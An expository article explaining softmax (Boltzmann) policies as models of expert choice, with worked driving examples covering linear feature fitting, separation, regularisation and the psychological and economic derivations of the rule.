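# Softmax and Boltzmann policies as models of expert behaviour

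## Experts, policies and the softmax rule

A softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, chooses among actions at random, with each action's probability growing exponentially with its score. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists use it to model people who usually, but not always, pick the better option. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from numerical rewards, researchers commonly use it both to select programs' actions and to interpret people's choices.

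A driver comes up behind a slow lorry on the same stretch of road ten times in a month. She overtakes nine times and stays behind once, although the road is equally clear each time. A model of this driver must at least give a probability for each action she might take in that situation, which is all a traffic simulation needs. An engineer who wants a car to drive as she would like also needs an account of what she wants (time, safety, fuel) and how those wants lead to her actions, including the time she stayed behind.

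### States, rewards and values

The usual setting for such models is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here her speed, the lorry's speed and the gap in the oncoming traffic. An *action* is something she can do in that state. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference. A *reward* function assigns a number to each step. *Discounting* multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

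A *policy* assigns a probability to each action available in each state. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions. An "expert" here is anyone whose behaviour is worth learning from, even if it is imperfect.

The *optimal action value*, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected total of discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies

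$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The recursion brings later consequences into the present choice: overtaking costs fuel now and may save ten minutes further on.

There are two broad ways to learn from the driver's record. *Behavioural cloning* fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of state and action, much as one would train any classifier. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the reward function she is pursuing. This requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The inferred reward is also ambiguous, because several different rewards usually lead to the same behaviour.

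### The softmax rule

Give each action a score $h(s,a)$. The softmax rule is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, h(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, h(s,b))}.$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The odds of action $a$ over action $b$ are $\exp(\beta\,(h(s,a) - h(s,b)))$, so only differences in score matter, and adding 1,000 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The multiplier $\beta$ is called the *inverse temperature*, or rationality coefficient.

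Suppose that overtaking is worth 3 to the driver, staying behind 2, and stopping dead in the lane −1. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| β | Overtake | Stay behind | Stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

At $\beta = 0$ the scores have no influence, so the choice is uniformly random. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best action, or to the best actions if several tie. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore read $\beta$ as a measure of how well the person optimises. The naming can confuse newcomers. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ a "temperature", although a large $\beta$ corresponds to a cold system, and other papers write the same quantity as $\alpha$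 or work with $1/\beta$.

Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that we can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards from choices, so a value of $\beta$ means little on its own. Suppose the driver can only overtake or stay behind, and overtakes nine times in ten. The best fit then has $\beta$ times the gap in value equal to $\ln 9$, about 2.2. A gap of 1 with $\beta = 2.2$ fits as well as a gap of 2.2 with $\beta = 1$, so a careful driver with a slight preference can behave the same as a careless one with a strong preference.

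The obvious alternative model assumes that the expert always takes the best action. Under that model, any reward that makes overtaking strictly better gives the tenth encounter, and therefore the whole record, probability zero. The only rewards that fit the record are those that make overtaking and staying behind exactly equal, including the reward that is zero everywhere. One lapse therefore cancels the evidence from nine overtakes. Softmax gives the lapse a modest probability, so the lapse weakens the evidence that she prefers overtaking without eliminating it.

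The ε-greedy rule also allows for lapses. It takes the best action, except that a fixed share ε of the time it picks uniformly from all available actions, including the best one. With three actions and ε at 15%, the driver takes the best action, overtaking, 90% of the time. She stays behind 5% of the time and stops in the lane another 5%, since the rule treats all inferior actions alike. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 2.2$, she stops in the lane only about once in 7,400 encounters. This is one reason to prefer softmax as a description of people, whose serious mistakes tend to be rarer than their minor ones.

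Pitis points out another difference, which appears when the list of options changes. Under ε-greedy, the odds of overtaking against staying behind are about 12 to 1 without the option of stopping and 18 to 1 with it, even though hardly anyone would stop. Under softmax, the odds are 9 to 1 in both cases. This constancy is convenient, but it is a substantive assumption about the chooser, and people can violate it.

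The rule also does not describe someone who is getting better at the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats a fixed $\beta$ as a model of noise in choice, not of learning or exploration. The paper models a novice by applying softmax to the learner's current estimates of the action values, which it assumes converge to the true values.

### Two models with one formula

The softmax rule works with any scores. Two ways of defining them give quite different models, and the literature uses "softmax" and "Boltzmann" loosely for both.

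In a *linear softmax policy* the score is a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot x(s,a)$. The features $x(s,a)$ are numbers that describe the state and the action, such as the gap in the oncoming traffic for an overtaking move. The weights $\theta$ are fitted to the driver's record and can take any size, so a separate $\beta$ is redundant. A large weight on the traffic gap means that she overtakes more often when the gap is long. It does not mean that she values long gaps, because the model is only a compact description of her behaviour.

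In a *Boltzmann-rational policy* the score is the optimal action value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))}.$$

The softmax rule explains an expert's behaviour by assuming a reward, calculating each action's value under that reward, and treating departures from the best action as noise. Skalse and Abate describe it as a form of noisy optimality.

The two models make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the county opens a dual carriageway two miles ahead, where overtaking is safe. Staying behind the lorry now delays the driver by two minutes instead of twenty. Someone using the Boltzmann-rational model can recompute $Q^*$ from the same reward and the new road, and will predict less overtaking before the driver has ever used that road. A linear softmax policy whose features cover only the traffic around her car will still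 predict that she overtakes nine times in ten, because none of its inputs has changed.

But this advantage depends on having the right reward. The standard behavioural models leave some ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used in the environment it was learned in, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will transfer to a new one.

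The models coincide when $Q^*$ is linear in the features. If $Q^*(s,a) = w \cdot x(s,a) + c(s)$, then setting $\theta = \beta w$ produces identical probabilities, because $c(s)$ is the same for every action in a state and cancels. In a one-step problem, such as a commuter choosing between car and train with no later consequences, $Q^*$ is the reward, so a linear reward is enough. $Q^*$ is also linear when there is a separate feature for every pair of state and action, since any function is linear in those features. In a problem with many steps, a reward that is linear in the features is generally not enough, because $Q^*$ also includes the value of the best future, and which future is best depends on the weights.

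There is a converse that limits how much the explanatory model can claim. Take any linear softmax policy, divide its scores by $\beta$ and call the result $Q^*$. The reward

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\right]$$

makes those numbers the true optimal values. So every linear softmax policy is Boltzmann-rational for *some* reward, possibly a bizarre one. It follows that a good fit to the driver's record cannot by itself establish that she was pursuing a reward with occasional slips. The claim gets its content from restrictions on the reward (say, that it depends only on time, fuel and risk) or from predictions about roads she has not yet driven.

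$Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour after the present step, which is odd for an agent who errs now and will presumably err again. Many papers therefore use a distinct variant that replaces $Q^*$ with a *soft action value*, computed for an agent who continues to act randomly and gets credit for the entropy of her choices (how evenly she spreads them). Ghosal and colleagues use this variant for demonstrations but still call the human Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate, who distinguish the two variants, illustrate the idea with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if she misses no connection. A traveller who expects to make mistakes has reason to take the direct train even where a perfect planner would not.

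### Where the rule came from

The formula comes from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann used it in 1868 to give the probability that a physical system is in a state with energy $E$, proportional to $\exp(-E/kT)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ a constant. The minus sign makes low energies more likely, so it disappears when the scores measure something desirable. A hot system moves among all its states, while a cold one settles into the state with the lowest energy. Some theorists extend the analogy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists, as one justification for the rule, a model in which agents must spend energy to find out which option is best.

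Psychology reached the same form by another road. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer, a condition now known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). It implies that each option has a positive strength and that people choose in proportion to strength. Write the strengths as exponentials of scores and the result is softmax. (The word itself came later, from John Bridle's 1989 papers on the outputs of neural networks.)

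In economics the rule became the logit model. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he began thinking about discrete choices in the mid-1960s, drawing on the theorists Luce, Thurstone and Marschak. He attributed the randomness to differences in people's tastes, with the attributes of the options determining where in the range of tastes people switch from one option to another. Under this interpretation, a 90% probability of choosing an option can mean that 90% of people prefer it and nobody makes a mistake.

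McFadden tested the approach on the Bay Area's new rail system, BART, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team's models predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that their forecast was accurate partly for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. Econometricians later extended the logit model to choices over time, and Pitis notes that John Rust's 1987 work already contained the recursion behind soft action values, decades before reinforcement learning researchers used it.

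Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted softmax for practical reasons. A program that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover that another is better. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a tension between choosing the best action and "starving" the others, and cites two established learning algorithms, SARSA and REINFORCE, as examples of methods that use softmax to ease it. This argument is about how an agent should choose while it learns, and it gives no reason to think that drivers choose in the same way.

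The first work on inverse reinforcement learning, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, assumed that demonstrators act optimally. Ghosal and colleagues recount how several groups with different motivations later converged, within about two years, on the Boltzmann form for modelling people: Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe in 2007, Ramachandran and Amir also in 2007, and Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. Baker's group were cognitive scientists studying how people infer one another's goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this line of work as inverse planning, in which an observer infers someone's mental state by running a model of that person's decision-making backwards.

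The same rule has since spread beyond demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, each output's score is its reward, and the sum in the formula has two terms. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls the Boltzmann assumption the standard model of human decisions in this field, and notes that the usual methods hold $\beta$ fixed across all the feedback. Many of these methods leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which Ghosal and colleagues observe is equivalent to setting it to 1.

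## How a softmax over linear features sets action probabilities

The driver is now on a three-lane motorway in France, in the middle lane behind another lorry. She can stay where she is, overtake on the left, or move right into the slow lane. Each action has two features, the minutes it saves compared with staying and its risk, which is 1 for overtaking and 0 for the other two. Moving right loses her a minute, so its time saved is −1. Suppose the weights are 1 on time saved and −1 on risk.

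| Action | Time saved | Risk | Score | Probability | Probability with β doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Overtake | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Move right | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 4.09, gives the probabilities. Doubling $\beta$ changes the scores to 0, 2 and −2, which shifts most of the other two actions' probability to overtaking. Moving right loses the largest proportion of its probability.

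Because the scores are linear in the features, the log-odds between two actions are linear in the difference between their features:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \theta \cdot \big(x(s,a) - x(s,b)\big).$$

Overtaking differs from staying by (2, 1), which gives log-odds of 2 − 1 = 1 and odds of 2.72 to 1. It differs from moving right by (3, 1), which gives log-odds of 2 and odds of 7.39 to 1.

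If a slower lorry lets overtaking save three minutes instead of two, the log-odds of overtaking against either alternative rise by 1, and a fourth minute adds another 1. The probability of overtaking goes from 0.665 to 0.844 and then to 0.936, because equal steps in log-odds change the probability less as it nears one. Linearity also means that the fourth minute counts as much as the first, and that a minute counts the same however dangerous the manoeuvre. The driver may not agree with this, and a modeller who doubts it has to add features, such as time multiplied by risk.

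### Shifts and scale

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 5, 6 and 4 give the same probabilities as 0, 1 and −1. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of course slides, makes the same point about utilities.

A feature affects the action probabilities only if its value differs between actions. Suppose the modeller adds a feature for rain, equal to 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. Rain has the same value for all three actions, so it adds the same amount to each score and cancels out, and the modeller cannot estimate its weight from any amount of data. If the modeller thinks that rain discourages overtaking, the feature has to equal 1 for overtaking on a wet day and 0 otherwise.

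The weights absorb the scale $\beta$, so $\beta = 2$ with weights (1, −1) gives the same policy as $\beta = 1$ with weights (2, −2). The data therefore cannot identify the scale, but Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that it still exists and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular context.

A second driver whose record yields weights of (2, −2) may thus have stronger preferences than the first or may choose more consistently. Choice Modelling Academy concludes that weights are not comparable across studies, since each data set has its own scale. Ratios of weights are safer to compare because the scale cancels. Here, both drivers would accept one unit of risk for each minute saved. This ambiguity does not affect predictions of what a driver does on the same road, but in inverse reinforcement learning, assuming the wrong $\beta$ can distort the inferred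 reward.

### The log-probability gradient

To fit the weights, we need to know how a small change in them alters the probability of an action the driver took. The logarithm of that probability has two parts:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \theta \cdot x(s,a) - \log \sum_b \exp\big(\theta \cdot x(s,b)\big).$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to $\theta$ is just $x(s,a)$. For the second part, the chain rule gives

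$$\frac{\sum_b \exp(\theta \cdot x(s,b))\, x(s,b)}{\sum_b \exp(\theta \cdot x(s,b))} = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, x(s,b),$$

which is the average of the features under the policy. Subtracting it gives the *log-probability gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, x(s,b).$$

The gradient of the chosen action's log probability with respect to the weights is that action's features minus the average features under the policy. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues derive the same expression in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* for the linear softmax, which they call a Gibbs distribution in a linear combination of features.

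In the motorway example, the policy's average time saved is 0.665 × 2 − 0.090 × 1 = 1.24 minutes, and its average risk is 0.665. If the driver stays, her action's features are (0, 0), so the gradient is about (−1.24, −0.67). Both weights should decrease because she saved less time and took less risk than the policy's average.

A step of one tenth of the gradient moves the weights to (0.88, −1.07), and the probability of staying rises from 0.245 to 0.294. The probability of moving right also rises, from 0.090 to 0.122, even though she did not move right, because the three actions share one set of weights. A lower weight on time reduces the penalty for the lost minute, so evidence about one action also changes the probabilities of others with similar features. This is useful if the features capture what matters to the driver, but harmful otherwise.

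The gradients for the other two actions are (0.76, 0.33) for overtaking and (−2.24, −0.67) for moving right. Moving right is the least probable action, and observing it would change the time weight most. The average of the three gradients, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is exactly zero. So when the policy is correct, the gradients from the different actions cancel out over many encounters.

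### Fitting the weights to a record

Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the weights that make the whole record most probable. In practice one maximises the log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded actions:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

For a linear softmax, this is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which statisticians call multinomial logistic regression. *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) uses the textbook form, which takes one outcome as a reference and gives every other outcome its own intercept and weights on features of the case, such as the weather or the driver's age. We can rewrite this form as a linear softmax by giving each action its own block of features, which holds the case's features when we score that action and zeros when we score any other. The rain feature above is a small example.

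None of this requires a theory of why the driver acts as she does. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) remarks that the multinomial logit can be used "(misused)" without any reference to the theory of choice. A behavioural cloner uses it this way, which is legitimate as long as nobody interprets the weights as the driver's values.

The gradient of $L$ is the sum of the log-probability gradients over the record. It must be zero at the maximum, so the total of each feature over the actions the driver took equals the total that the policy predicts in the same states. Bierlaire derives this condition for the logit model in *Maximum likelihood estimation*. The totals only have to match over the whole record, so a policy can predict too much overtaking in heavy traffic and too little in light traffic if the errors cancel and no feature distinguishes the two traffic conditions.

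Suppose that over twenty encounters on the same stretch of motorway, the driver overtakes twelve times, stays six times and moves right twice. Her average time saved is (12 × 2 − 2 × 1)/20 = 1.1 minutes, and her average risk is 0.6. The weights (1, −1) predict 1.24 and 0.67, both slightly too high. With three actions and two weights, we can solve for the best fit directly. The odds of staying against moving right are 3 to 1, so the time weight is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The odds of overtaking against staying are 2 to 1, so twice the time weight plus the risk weight must equal $\ln 2 = 0.69$, which makes the risk weight −1.50. The fitted policy exactly reproduces her frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, and therefore her averages.

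Most problems have more states and no such shortcut, so a computer maximises the log-likelihood $L$ step by step. Any local maximum it finds is also a global maximum, because $L$ is concave. The matrix of second derivatives for one encounter is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the policy, and a variance is never negative, so $L$ never curves upwards in any direction. Bierlaire credits this concavity result to McFadden's work of 1974. Choice Modelling Academy's *Model estimation and outputs* (2025) explains that the maximum is unique if one exists, whereas scores that are not linear in the weights can produce many local maxima, and a bad starting point can trap the search in one of them. Scores computed by a neural network are not linear in its weights, so they can cause this problem. Even with linear scores, the maximum is unique only if no feature duplicates a combination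 of the others. If fuel used were always proportional to time saved, the record would determine only a combination of their two weights.

Near-duplicate features are a more common problem, as in the motorway example. Overtaking is both the fastest action and the only risky one, so time and risk have a correlation of 0.97 under the policy with weights (1, −1). At those weights the gradient for the twenty encounters is about (−2.8, −1.3). Plain gradient ascent would therefore begin by lowering the time weight, although its best value, 1.10, is above the starting value of 1. Newton's method also uses the second derivatives, which account for the correlation, and reaches (1.12, −1.55) in one step.

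The correlation also limits what we can learn about the driver. The best-fitting weights make the record only about 1.2 times as likely as the original weights, (1, −1), do, but they imply a different trade-off between time and risk. Under the best fit, one unit of risk offsets 1.37 minutes saved, compared with one minute under the original weights. Twenty encounters with the same three options are enough to predict her behaviour on that road fairly well, but far too few to measure this trade-off. Encounters in which a safe option saves time, or a risky one saves little, would help far more than more encounters of the same kind.

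In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give linear softmax policies as an example of a class for which the amount of data required grows at most polylogarithmically (as a power of the logarithm) with the number of steps in the task. Small errors in the fitted policy therefore need not compound in a way that makes long tasks require vastly more data. The guarantee assumes that the expert's own policy belongs to the class.

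### When the weights run off to infinity

Suppose the driver had overtaken in all twenty encounters. The weights (1, −1) give each of these choices a probability of 0.665. Doubling the weights gives 0.867, and multiplying them by ten gives 0.99995. Each increase makes the record more likely, so the likelihood has no maximum, and the fitting program keeps enlarging the weights until it stops with an error or an arbitrary answer. No finite weights satisfy the matching condition either, because the driver's average features are (2, 1), the same as those of overtaking, and a softmax with finite weights always gives the other actions some probability.

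Statisticians call this *complete separation*. For choices among several actions, it occurs when some weight vector $w$ ranks the chosen action strictly first in every recorded state:

$$w \cdot \big(x(s_i,a_i) - x(s_i,b)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } b \neq a_i.$$

If $w$ scores the expert's chosen action strictly highest in every recorded state, multiplying $w$ by ever larger numbers drives the probability of the recorded choices towards one. We therefore cannot estimate the weights of an expert who is perfectly consistent with some linear score.

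The weights can diverge even when the driver is inconsistent. Suppose she overtakes fourteen times, stays six times and never moves right. The likelihood is highest when the odds of overtaking against staying are 14 to 6, which fixes one combination of the two weights, and the probability of moving right is as small as possible. The weights (3, −5.15) meet the first requirement, and so do (10, −19.15), which make moving right much rarer. Along this path, the time she would apparently give up to avoid one unit of risk approaches two minutes. That is just the time that overtaking saves, so we learn nothing about her from it. This is *quasi-complete separation*, in which, under some weight vector, the chosen action never scores below another but sometimes ties with one. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) cites a theorem by Albert and Anderson that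 covers both cases for logistic regression with two outcomes: a finite estimate exists if and only if the data overlap, meaning that every weight vector gets at least one observation right and at least one wrong.

Choice data are especially prone to separation. In ordinary logistic regression with one feature, separation requires the feature's values for all the "yes" cases to lie on one side of its values for all the "no" cases. *Regularisation Paths for Conditional Logistic Regression* (2014) points out that the conditional model compares options within a group, so separation only has to hold within each group. A driver who always takes the fastest available option produces separated data, even if an option she rejected on the motorway saved more minutes than one she chose in town. The paper also notes that very large estimates cause instability and rounding errors in the fitting algorithms.

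The usual fix is regularisation, which subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the squared size of the weights. *Parametric families on large binary spaces* (2010) proposes this for separated data and describes it as a Gaussian prior, meaning a prior belief that the weights are probably near zero. With this penalty, a finite best fit always exists. For the driver who overtakes twenty times out of twenty, a penalty of half the sum of squared weights gives weights of about (1.46, 0.67) and a 96.7% chance of overtaking. A penalty a tenth as strong gives weights of about (2.17, 1.03) and a 99.5% chance.

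Both fits predict her behaviour sensibly, but their weights are easy to misread. The size of the weights depends heavily on the penalty, which the analyst chose. The weight on risk is positive, as if she enjoyed danger, because the penalty favours splitting weight between the two features that distinguish overtaking, and risk is one of them. A driver who dislikes risk but values time more could produce exactly the same record.

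### Choices that no weights can produce

Regularisation deals with fits that have no finite solution. A fit can also have a finite solution that is wrong because no weights could reproduce the expert's behaviour.

Suppose the driver follows the lorry at one of five distances, from 1 (very close) to 5 (far back), and the distance $x$ is the only feature. The probability of each distance is proportional to $\exp(\theta x)$, so each distance is $e^\theta$ times as likely as the one before it. The probabilities rise with distance if $\theta$ is positive, fall if it is negative, and are equal if it is zero, so they cannot rise and then fall.

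Suppose the driver prefers the middle distance and strays equally often to either side. Her average distance is 3. The fitted model must have the same average, and only $\theta = 0$ achieves it, so maximum likelihood gives a driver with no preference at all:

| Following distance | Driver | Fit with distance only | Fit with distance and its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 24% |
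| 3 | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 4% |

More data would not help, since the average stays at 3 however long we watch her. We would also see no sign of the problem during optimisation, because the log-likelihood is concave, the search converges, and the model's average feature matches hers exactly.

Adding the squared distance as a second feature removes most of the misfit. The best weights are about 3.6 on distance and −0.6 on its square, which makes the score a downward parabola with its peak at 3. The average log-probability of a choice rises from −1.61 to −1.30, close to the −1.29 that her true probabilities would give. The score is still linear in the weights, so the fitting problem stays concave. A model with a separate indicator feature for each distance can reproduce any set of positive probabilities, but it can't predict anything about a sixth distance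 because it treats the distances as unrelated labels.

With several features, the same limit takes a geometric form. If an action's features are a weighted average of other actions' features, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the motorway example, a fourth action could be closing up on the lorry, which saves a third of a minute at a third of the risk of overtaking. Its features (1/3, 1/3) are the average of those of the other three actions. Whatever weights the features have, closing up can never be the single most probable action or have a probability above 25%, so the model cannot represent a driver who habitually tailgates.

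The best-known cases of this problem come from language models, whose last layer is usually a linear softmax over words. Each word has a fixed feature vector, and the network computes new weights for each context. *Stolen Probability* (2020) shows that a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the region that their weighted averages fill) loses probability to them for the reason just given, and finds the effect relatively common in smaller models. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) discusses a related limit across contexts. The true log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each word. If this table has full rank $M$, meaning roughly that its rows and columns contain no redundancy, a linear softmax with fewer than $M - 1$ dimensions cannot reproduce it.

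*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that $2k$ is the minimum number of dimensions a linear softmax needs to represent an even split among any $k$ of the available options. For example, if a driver chooses how far to stay behind the car ahead, singling out any one distance takes two features, $x$ and $x^2$. If she instead keeps distance 2 on some days and distance 4 on others, but never 1, 3 or 5, her score needs two separate peaks of equal height. The function $-c(x-2)^2(x-4)^2$ with a large $c$ has this shape, and expanding it requires powers of $x$ up to the fourth. Each further habit requires two more powers. A person who alternates between distinct ways of doing a task can therefore be much harder to imitate with a linear softmax than someone who uses one way imprecisely.

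In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) use the monotonicity limit to question what behavioural cloning can guarantee. Their Appendix D describes a problem with a single state, actions with one numerical feature $\varphi(a)$, and a true reward proportional to that feature. The expert follows a "softmax quadratic" policy, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\varphi(a)^2)$, so it favours the two extreme actions, unlike the driver who keeps to the middle. In the case they plot, with five actions and features from −2 to 2, the expert takes each extreme action 47% of the time and the middle one less than 1% of the time. A linear softmax policy is monotone in the feature, so it can favour at most one end. They conclude that with more than two actions no linear softmax comes close to the expert in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two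 probability distributions.

The conclusion holds only when the features are centred at zero, as they are in the plotted example. The general formula in the appendix, $\varphi(a) = a - A/2$ for $A$ actions, is off-centre by half a unit. Squaring and exponentiating magnify that asymmetry, so with five actions the expert would take the last action 96% of the time. A linear softmax with a large weight imitates that behaviour quite well.

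But a policy that describes the expert poorly can still earn the same reward. In the centred example, the maximum-likelihood linear softmax is uniform, and its average feature is zero, the same as the expert's. Since the reward is proportional to the feature, the two policies earn the same average reward, although they behave very differently. Moulin and colleagues leave open whether a general guarantee can be based on this, with the error measured in average features instead of action probabilities. Their algorithm, SPOIL, avoids the issue by making no assumption about the form of the expert's policy.

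## What the softmax form assumes about how an expert chooses

Better features improve the scores in a softmax model, but they do not change the rule that turns scores into probabilities. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have derived this rule from quite different assumptions about the chooser. Their derivations show what an analyst assumes about an expert by fitting a softmax, and when those assumptions are likely to be wrong.

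### Odds that depend only on the gap in value

Luce's condition, IIA, does not by itself imply the exponential form, because it doesn't specify how an option's strength depends on its value. Someone who chose options in proportion to their value would also satisfy it. With options worth 3 and 2, this person would favour the first at odds of 1.5 to 1. If both values rose by 10, the odds would fall to 1.08 to 1.

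The exponential needs the further assumption that the odds depend only on the difference in value. Pitis calls this stronger condition *Policy IIA*. Let $\psi(d)$ be the odds of choosing one action over another that is worth $d$ less. Suppose that $a$ is worth $d_1$ more than $b$, and $b$ is worth $d_2$ more than $c$. The odds of $a$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$, so

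$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2).$$

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation. If better actions are always more probable, its only solutions are $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta > 0$. For example, if a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 must give 27 to 1.

The argument needs three actions. With two, the only consistency requirement is that $\psi(-d) = 1/\psi(d)$, and many curves satisfy it. One is the probit model, in which the probability of choosing the better action follows the cumulative normal curve. A gap of 1 then gives a probability of 84%, or odds of 5.3 to 1, and a gap of 2 gives 98%, or odds of 43 to 1. Since 5.3 squared is 28, not 43, these odds cannot all hold in a single choice among three actions spaced 1 apart. Pitis makes this point about the pairwise comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for which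 softmax is a natural model but not one that IIA requires.

Luce's derivation assumes that the odds of choosing one action over another don't depend on which other actions are available. It doesn't explain why the chooser is inconsistent. Pitis suggests testing the assumption directly by picking two actions, adding or removing others, and checking whether the log-odds between the two change.

### Choosing the best of several noisy values

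The random utility derivation does give a reason for the inconsistency. The expert perceives each action's value with some error, $Q(a) + \varepsilon_a$, and always takes the action that seems best at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution,

$$\Pr(\varepsilon_a \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-\beta x}\right),$$

the choices follow a softmax. To see why, consider the probability that action $a$ has perceived value $x$ while all the others fall below $x$, and add this up over every $x$. With $S = \sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}$, the exponentials combine into

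$$\pi(a) = e^{\beta Q(a)} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta e^{-\beta x} \exp\left(-S e^{-\beta x}\right) dx = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{S}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how accurately the expert perceives values. The standard deviation of the error in each perceived value is about $1.28/\beta$. For the driver who overtakes nine times in ten, with $\beta = 2.2$ and a gap of 1 between the values, the standard deviation is 0.58.

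The converse also holds. McFadden states that independent errors with a common distribution produce Luce's rule only if that distribution is Gumbel (he calls it Weibull, as some economists then did). Pitis credits John Yellott (1977) with the result for three or more options. Normal errors, which Thurstone assumed in 1927, give the probit model.

The assumption that an expert's errors, such as a driver's misjudgements, follow a Gumbel distribution is unintuitive. Matějka and McKay (2015) remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that it has no clear economic or psychological justification. As a possible justification, Pitis mentions that someone who repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy estimates may end up with roughly Gumbel errors, because the largest of many random draws often tends towards that distribution. Nobody has yet made this argument exact for sequential decisions.

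The noise can also represent differences in taste between people, as it does for McFadden. This reading and independent errors imply the same pattern of choices when each person chooses once, but different patterns when the same people choose repeatedly. Suppose 90% of choices are to overtake. If every driver errs independently 10% of the time, 81% of drivers overtake on both of two occasions. If nine drivers in ten always overtake and the tenth never does, 90% overtake both times. One expert's repeated choices therefore support softmax only if her own choices vary.

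### Paying for precision

A third argument is that the expert could choose the best action every time but doesn't find it worth the effort, so her suboptimal choices are not mistakes.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a chooser who starts with some default behaviour $p_0$ and pays to change it. They assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability beforehand, that less probable events cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies all of this, so an event of probability $p$ costs $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$. The chooser then maximises average reward minus the average cost of departing from the default:

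$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a) \log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The solution is $p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$, which is the ordinary softmax when the default is uniform. For the driver who values overtaking at 3, staying behind at 2 and stopping in the lane at −1, with $\beta = 1$, the trade-off looks like this:

| Policy | Average reward | Cost of precision | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
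| Always overtake | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| Choose uniformly | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Softmax | 2.68 | 0.45 | 2.23 |

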